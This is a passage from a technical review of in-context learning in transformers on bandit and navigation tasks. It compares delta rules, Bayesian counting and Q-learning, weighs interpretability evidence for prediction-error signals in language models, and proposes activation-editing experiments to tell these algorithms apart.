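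The most detailed comparison of reasoning efforts, *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), measures how well players gather evidence separately from how well they use it. Players press buttons that flash red or green. One of the four buttons flashes red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and after 2 to 15 presses the player has to identify the 90% button. The best possible strategy succeeds in 68% of games, and people succeeded in about 61%. Across eight models that played with both little and extended reasoning, the extra reasoning reduced losses from misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points and losses from choosing uninformative buttons by 3.0.

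Guiomar and colleagues fitted these choices with a distorted Bayesian learner, which computes the exact posterior, then weights the evidence from each press by its age. Positive values of the memory parameter make old evidence fade exponentially, as a discount factor does. Negative values do the reverse, so the first few presses dominate. Extended reasoning moved most models towards weighting all presses equally, made their final answers follow the evidence more closely, and tended to reduce repetition.

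The negative values matter for the other fits in this section because a delta rule with a constant rate always gives the latest outcome the most weight, as does any filter with a discount factor below 1. Neither can represent a learner that gives early outcomes more weight, as gpt-oss-20b did at low reasoning effort according to this fit. A delta rule would have to describe such a learner with a low learning rate or a high inverse temperature, which is what the fits to GPT-4.1 and the other planet explorers found. However, the distorted Bayesian learner beat a weak baseline, based only on how often each player picked each button, and was not compared with a delta rule. Its fit can show how a model departs from Bayesian updating but offers little evidence that the model starts from a Bayesian posterior.

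The newest models in these fits, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, date from late 2025, so the fits lag behind current technology. The study that tested these three asked for a single letter as the answer. Its listed settings don't specify reasoning effort, so hidden reasoning might explain some of the differences between the models. Studies that allow reasoning also limit it differently. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) set no limit for Gemini but, to save computation, limited OLMo and Qwen to 150 tokens of reasoning, which leaves little room for tallying a long record.

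A calculation that a model writes out before choosing may not explain its choice. Guiomar and colleagues cite several studies in which models' stated reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers. A researcher could easily check this in a bandit task by changing one of the averages in the written reasoning, leaving the record of outcomes as it is, and seeing whether the choice follows the changed average or the record.

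## What it means for a transformer to run one algorithm rather than another

When a model answers with a single letter, it calculates its choice inside the forward pass and leaves no written average to edit. A researcher who says that this calculation is a delta rule could mean three things. The weakest claim is that the model makes the same choices as a delta rule after any history. A stronger claim is that it keeps the same summary of the past, which for a delta rule is one value per machine. The strongest is that it follows the same steps, computing a prediction error and using it to correct the old value. Fits to choices are evidence about the weakest claim but provide little evidence about the other two.

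### Same summary, different choices or steps

Two learners can hold the same beliefs and still act differently. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, divide a learner into a state, an update and a decision rule. They trained small transformers to identify a hidden target by querying noisy tools, each with a cost. They rewarded some networks for the final answer and others for the immediate progress from each query. They could decode the Bayesian posterior from both groups with similar accuracy. They then picked 1,024 histories on which a planner that considers all remaining queries makes a different choice from one that looks a single query ahead. Networks trained on the final answer matched the full planner's choice on 89% of these histories, while networks trained on immediate progress matched it on only 11%.

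Learners can also share a summary and update it by different steps. Suppose one learner stores the wins w and pulls n on a machine, and adds to these totals after every pull. Another stores an estimate m along with n, and updates m by a delta rule with a rate of 1/(n + 3). Their estimates always agree, as an earlier section showed. Their stored states are interchangeable too, because

m = (w + 1) / (n + 2) and w = m × (n + 2) − 1

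After three wins in four pulls, the counter holds (3, 4) and the delta-rule learner holds (0.667, 4). Another win takes them to (4, 5) and (0.714, 5), and the formulas still convert each pair into the other. In the state-machine comparison of Mikulik and colleagues, each learner would simulate the other perfectly, but only the delta-rule learner calculates a prediction error. A researcher can't distinguish the two from their choices, and reading out their states doesn't help much, because anyone who can recover w and n can work out m.

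A transformer can look back at the entire history, so it doesn't have to summarise it. Wu and colleagues note that any learner fits their scheme if its state is the entire history. A claim about a transformer's summary therefore has to be about which differences between histories affect its later behaviour, or about what it has computed and stored along the way.

### A delta rule without prediction errors

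A constant-rate delta rule gives each older reward a smaller weight, as the opening section showed. Written as a single sum, the estimate after n pulls of a machine that started with value V₀ is

V = (1 − α)ⁿ × V₀ + Σ α(1 − α)ᵏ × (reward k pulls before the latest)

where k runs from 0 to n − 1. The weights always add up to 1, so the estimate is a weighted average of the starting value and all the rewards.

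Attention gives each earlier token a score, exponentiates the scores, divides the results by their total to get weights, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' contents. To reproduce the delta rule, the scores only have to fall linearly with age, by −ln(1 − α) per pull. In an example with α = 0.3, a token at the start of the prompt supplies a starting value of 0.5, and three pulls give a win, a loss and a win.

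| Token | Content | Score | Weight | Content × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | −1.070 | 0.343 | 0.172 |
| Pull 1, win | 1 | −1.917 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| Pull 2, loss | 0 | −1.561 | 0.210 | 0 |
| Pull 3, win | 1 | −1.204 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The total is 0.619. The ordinary delta rule reaches it by computing estimates of 0.650 and 0.455 and prediction errors of +0.500, −0.650 and +0.545. None of these five numbers appears in the attention calculation, which handles all three rewards at once. A network that used the attention calculation would match a delta rule perfectly in every fit, including the order tests, without comparing any reward with an expectation.

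The same mechanism can also do Bayesian counting. If the scores don't fall with age, and the prompt begins with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, every outcome gets a weight of 1/(n + 2). The average is then (w + 1)/(n + 2), the Bayesian estimate for fixed odds with a uniform prior, which is 0.6 for these three pulls. If the scores do fall with age, the same tokens give the discounted counting that Gupta and colleagues fitted to language models. So a network could move from Bayesian counting to something close to a delta rule by changing a single number, the rate at which its attention scores fall with age.

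With two machines, the scores have to depend on how many times the player has since pulled the same machine, so an earlier layer must number each machine's pulls. It would be simpler for the scores to fall with every trial, but then a machine's past rewards would lose weight relative to its next reward while the player was pulling the other machine. If the player has pulled a machine for a long time, leaves it for six trials and comes back, the effective learning rate on the next pull is 0.78 instead of 0.30. A Kalman filter also learns faster after a gap, because it tracks growing uncertainty. Here the same pattern would come from the positions of the tokens, without any representation of uncertainty.

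There is some reason to expect transformers to use sums rather than step-by-step updates. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each consisting of one layer of attention plus further processing. A token can read only the previous block's output for another token, so a value passed from pull to pull needs one block per update. Llama 3 70B has 80 blocks, so at one update per block it would run out before the end of a 100-trip record. Wu and colleagues prove a related result. Their general method for turning a learning algorithm into a transformer uses a number of blocks proportional to the length of the episode. If the learner's state depends only on a sum of contributions from separate trials, three blocks are enough for any fixed maximum length, though their components may need to be larger.

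Bayesian updating often has this form. If a machine pays out either 80% or 20% of the time, each win adds ln 4 to the log odds that it is an 80% machine, and each loss subtracts ln 4. The unrolled delta rule also has this form if each record includes its position in the sequence. Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that estimates the value of each action in each state, generally doesn't, because each update uses estimates that earlier updates have changed. These results give a sufficient depth, but a network might find a way to do Q-learning with fewer layers.

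### Trained networks with unfamiliar methods

A network may have learned an algorithm that researchers did not think to compare. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) used Lee and colleagues' decision-pretraining method to train a three-layer transformer to navigate. The network received a record of exploration in a new environment, then a query location, and learned to predict the best move from there. The environments were 5 × 5 grids and branching mazes. Each location had a random code new to the network, so it had to infer the layout from the record.

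In the grids, the network came close to its best performance after encountering the reward once. Q-learning agents trained to convergence on the same records did worse. The network also took shortcuts through places missing from the record in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves.

Fang and Rajan first checked whether the network relied on values. In the grids, they could decode a location's value well but its straight-line distance to the goal even better, which suggests that the apparent value signal really reflected distance. In the mazes, they could decode value only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent from further away. They then tested whether the network planned. If it traced a route when it had to choose, the query token would need information about the places along the way, but blocking its attention to those places made little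 difference.

The network instead seems to use a different method in each environment. In a grid, the first two layers arrange the locations on a map, the second layer computes the direction from the query location to the goal, and the network moves that way. In a maze, the best move is a left or right turn at only six of the 127 locations, and back towards the root at the rest. The network marks the tokens of past moves that lie on the route between the root and the reward. If there is a marked token for the query location, the network takes the turn from it. Otherwise it heads back. The last layer's output hardly changed when the researchers let it attend only to past moves involving the query location, but it got worse when they allowed only unmarked ones.

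They conclude that the method is neither standard model-free learning, which adjusts values from prediction errors, nor standard model-based learning, which plans with a map of the environment. The evidence against a value-based method is good. The case against planning depends more on how planning is defined. The maze network links moves into a route, starting largely from the reward, before it processes the query, and this could be called planning in advance.

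For bandits, the more useful finding is that earlier tokens can hold computed results as well as raw experience. A transformer reading a list of pulls could store an updated estimate at each entry and use only the latest one, or it could reread every outcome each time it chooses. These are different algorithms even if they produce the same choices.

Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, developed a way to compare summaries using a learner's choice probabilities. They plot how much each kind of outcome changes the log odds of choosing one option over the other. In a task where the better of two options sometimes switches, a delta rule drifts towards indifference after repeated losses. A Bayesian learner that knows one option is good and the other bad treats a loss on A exactly like a win on B. An unexpected win on the less favoured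 option changes the log odds a lot under the delta rule but only a little under the Bayesian model.

The plot for a single-unit recurrent network fitted to a monkey's choices looked mostly like that of a delta rule. But the lines were curved, which means that the learning rate varied with the monkey's current preference. None of the standard models in the comparison had this feature.

Ji-An and colleagues also applied the method to a recurrent network that they had meta-trained for reward. In its task, each first choice usually leads to one of two states but occasionally to the other, and the states differ in how often they give a reward. Earlier researchers had concluded from choices and prediction-error signals that such networks do model-based reinforcement learning. Ji-An and colleagues found a much closer match to a Bayesian agent that tracks a single belief. The match was not exact.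 In such an agent, the current log odds and the new outcome determine the next log odds, whereas in the network the change also depended on earlier history.

The same test could apply to a bandit player. If a constant-rate delta rule describes its estimate for a machine, the current estimate and the next outcome determine the update. A counter's update also depends on the number of pulls, so its points would spread out. Such a spread would show that the network keeps more than one value per machine. The plot couldn't show which steps the network uses to compute the update, because a counter and a delta rule with a rate of 1/(n + 3) produce identical plots.

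### Prediction-error signals in a language model

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim about steps in a language model in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They studied Llama 3 70B, now an old model, on three tasks. In the main one, a choice of left or right leads to an apple or an orange, and a second choice of left or right earns points. The model played 100 games of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes to help it explore. It did better than chance, while the 8-billion-parameter version did not.

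Q-learning fitted the transformer's choices best, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729. A version that considers only immediate reward scored 2,864, and a model that only repeats past choices scored 5,745, worse than chance. By a rough count of the choices, Q-learning made each one only 2% to 3% more probable than the immediate-reward version did. Q-learning was bound to have some advantage if the transformer learned at all, because the first choice never earns points by itself. The same two choices always earned the same points, so a player could also find the best episode in the prompt and copy it, but the comparison did not include such a player.

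Demircan and colleagues then examined the model's internal activity, which at each position is a list of 8,192 numbers, most of them hard to interpret separately. For each of the 80 blocks, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild this activity from a small set of features, few of which are active at once. They searched for features that rose and fell with the prediction errors of their Q-learning model. The best match, a feature in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58. Its activity also jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the route to them in the middle of a game.

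A feature can correlate with prediction errors without encoding them. If a machine pays half the time, the prediction errors of a delta rule with α = 0.3 correlate at 0.92 with the rewards themselves, so a feature that only registers wins would look like a prediction-error signal. A real prediction-error signal also has to depend on the expected reward, falling as much when the expected reward rises by 0.2 as when the actual reward drops by 0.2. The fruit task separates errors from rewards better than a bandit does, because its points are fixed and the errors fade with practice while the rewards don't. But the researchers averaged the errors over the last four moves, which makes it harder to link a feature to any single error.

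Their interventions are more informative. When they set the block-34 feature to zero before each choice, the model earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting the feature with the weakest correlation to zero did not make the choices look less like Q-learning. Forcing the matched feature to a strongly negative value weakened the correlations of later features with both prediction errors and action values. So the feature affects behaviour. But losing a signal for "that went well" would make a network choose worse, however it used the signal. To show that the feature drives a temporal-difference update, a researcher would have to raise it by a known amount and find that the value of the action just taken, and no other, rises in proportion.

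In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a grid. The researchers found features that correlated at 0.75 or more with prediction errors, and removing four of them clearly hurt Llama's predictions. However, anyone who wants to predict a Q-learner's next move has good reason to track its values, so this task can't show how Llama learns when it plays for itself.

The third task had no rewards, which makes it the most direct test against counting. Llama was given 401 words generated by a random walk between linked items and predicted each next word. Demircan and colleagues compared its features with the matrix T of transition probabilities, which a learner can get by counting, and with the successor representation, which temporal-difference learning can build from prediction errors. The successor representation records how often each item will come up in future, giving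 less weight to later visits. The features correlated more strongly with the successor representation than with T, at 0.62 against 0.49. The gap was wider for the matching error signals, at 0.60 against 0.18. Removing the best-matching feature lowered Llama's prediction accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the maximum possible is 25%.

But a learner can also calculate the successor representation from counts:

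M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

where I is the identity matrix and γ the discount. A network that counted transitions and then looked several steps ahead would hold the same matrix without any temporal-difference learning. The result therefore counts against a learner that stops at one-step counts. It is weaker evidence against counting in general, although the strong match with the error signal would still need an explanation. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no account of the circuits that produce these features.

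Conversely, a model can contain information that has little influence on its choices. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained linear decoders to read the relative value of the available actions from inside two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B. In a grid task, the decoder identified the best move while the model preferred a worse one in 34% to 58% of situations. In simulated online shopping, the figure was 40% to 44%. Finding accurate values inside a transformer that plays bandit tasks would therefore not show that those values drive its choices.

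Luo and colleagues then tried to change the models' preferences. Shifting activity along the decoder's direction had small and inconsistent effects. Edits based on how activity naturally differs between better and worse actions worked more reliably, especially in later layers. So an edit along a decoder's direction can fail even when the network uses the information.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the name *dopamine neurons* for neurons whose activity follows temporal-difference errors, which are changes in the expected reward for a model's own answer from one paragraph to the next. The researchers estimated these changes by generating many continuations from each point. They trained the decoder directly on the errors, using only paragraphs where the expected reward changed by more than 0.3. The result may show that a model registers when its answer gets better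 or worse, but it is little evidence of how the model updates its estimate of a slot machine's value.

### From a possible algorithm to a learned one

Theorists also ask which algorithms a transformer could run. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, October 2026) proves that two attention layers are enough for one step of a slightly softened form of Q-learning. The first layer compares the possible next actions and averages their features, with nearly all the weight on the best action. The second subtracts the current value estimate from the reward plus discounted future value, then adds the scaled differences to the old parameters.

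A bandit has no next state, so for a single machine the update becomes

V′ = V + (α/n) × Σ (r − V)

where the sum runs over the n rewards in the prompt. With V = 0.5, α = 0.3 and the same win, loss and win as before, the new value is 0.55. Every reward is compared with the same old value, so shuffling them has no effect. An order test within one prompt would not detect this delta rule.

The construction does form prediction errors, but in an unexpected place. Each one appears, up to a constant factor, as the attention score between a past transition and the final token. A researcher who searched only the activity passed between layers, as Demircan and colleagues did, could miss it. (This layer uses linear attention, which allows negative weights. The softmax attention in most language models does not.)

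Training may not find a suitable set of weights even if one exists. Mo and colleagues trained their architecture on about 46 million random tasks and found that the weights did take on the predicted structure, including the part that selects the best next action. They gave no target values for the internal weights, but they trained the network to copy the output of the Q-learning update, supplied the current parameters in the prompt, fixed which tokens could attend to which, and set every weight outside the relevant blocks to zero at the start. Their convergence proof covers a smaller version of the network that starts close to a solution. Even there, the number of training steps needed in the worst case grows 32-fold each time the softening parameter halves. Many different settings of the weights also compute exactly the same update.

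Wu and colleagues trained transformers to copy three algorithms: a Bayesian planner, a bandit algorithm that adds a bonus to rarely tried machines, and Q-learning. The transformers reproduced all three well. The copy of Q-learning deteriorated most on episodes longer than those in training. One might expect this if Q-learning can't be reduced to a sum, but the three tests used different tasks.

These networks learned a named algorithm because they were trained to imitate it. Fang and Rajan's network was trained only on optimal moves, and the algorithm it learned was not Q-learning. Most of a language model's training uses neither kind of target, although its text may include some records of learners at work. The proofs make it reasonable to look for temporal-difference learning in a language model, but only experiments on that model can settle whether it is there. Wu and colleagues warn,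 however, that comparing behaviour identifies only the closest candidate, and that their decoders "do not identify a unique internal algorithm".

### Interventions that would separate the possibilities

Suppose a transformer has read the results of 20 pulls of a machine, ten of them wins, and estimates its payout probability at 0.5. To find out where the estimate comes from, a researcher could first block the final token from attending to any entry except the latest. If the network stores a summary at that entry, the estimate should stay the same. If the network instead computes the estimate from the individual outcomes each time, the blocked estimate should depend almost entirely on the last outcome.

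The next experiment is to change the estimate and measure how long the change lasts. The researcher edits the activity at the latest entry so that the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7, keeps that edit in place, and adds more outcomes to the list. The table shows how much higher later estimates should be than in an unedited run.

| What the network does | After one more outcome | After five more |
|---|---|---|
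| Passes on counts, or a value with a rate of 1/(n + 3) | 0.191 | 0.163 |
| Passes on a value with a constant rate of 0.3 | 0.140 | 0.034 |
| Recalculates from the whole record | 0 | 0 |

Copying stored activity from one run to another can show whether the network stores the number of pulls. A Bayesian with a uniform prior estimates a 0.5 chance of winning after one win and one loss, and also after ten of each. The researcher copies the activity from the long record into a run on the short one, then adds a win. If the network keeps counts, its estimate should rise to 0.522 instead of 0.600. If it stores only a value and updates at a constant rate, the copying should make no difference, provided its estimates for the two records were equal beforehand. This resembles the experiment in which Foucault and Meyniel changed a small recurrent network's certainty without changing its prediction.

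Neither experiment separates a counter from a learner that applies a rate of 1/(n + 3), because their stored states carry the same information. To separate them, the researcher has to interfere with the update itself. Suppose a candidate prediction-error signal appears after an outcome, and the researcher raises it by 0.2 without changing the outcome or the old estimate. In a delta rule with α = 0.3, the next estimate should be 0.06 higher. With a rate of 1/(n + 3), it should be 0.067 higher after the first pull but only 0.009 higher after the twenty-first, so the test works best early in the record. If the network counts wins, the estimate shouldn't change, even if the signal matches the prediction error perfectly. A language model could produce such a signal without using it to update the estimate, because it predicts the word that reports each outcome and its activations may then reflect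 whether that prediction was wrong.

A null result alone would not show that the network counts, because the edit itself might have failed. Luo and colleagues' experiments show that an edit can fail to change a quantity in the form the network uses, and in Demircan and colleagues' third task the error signal recovered within a few blocks of its removal. Copying activity from a real run with a larger surprise would be safer than adding a direction found by a decoder. The researcher should also check that the same kind of edit can change the estimate somewhere in the network.
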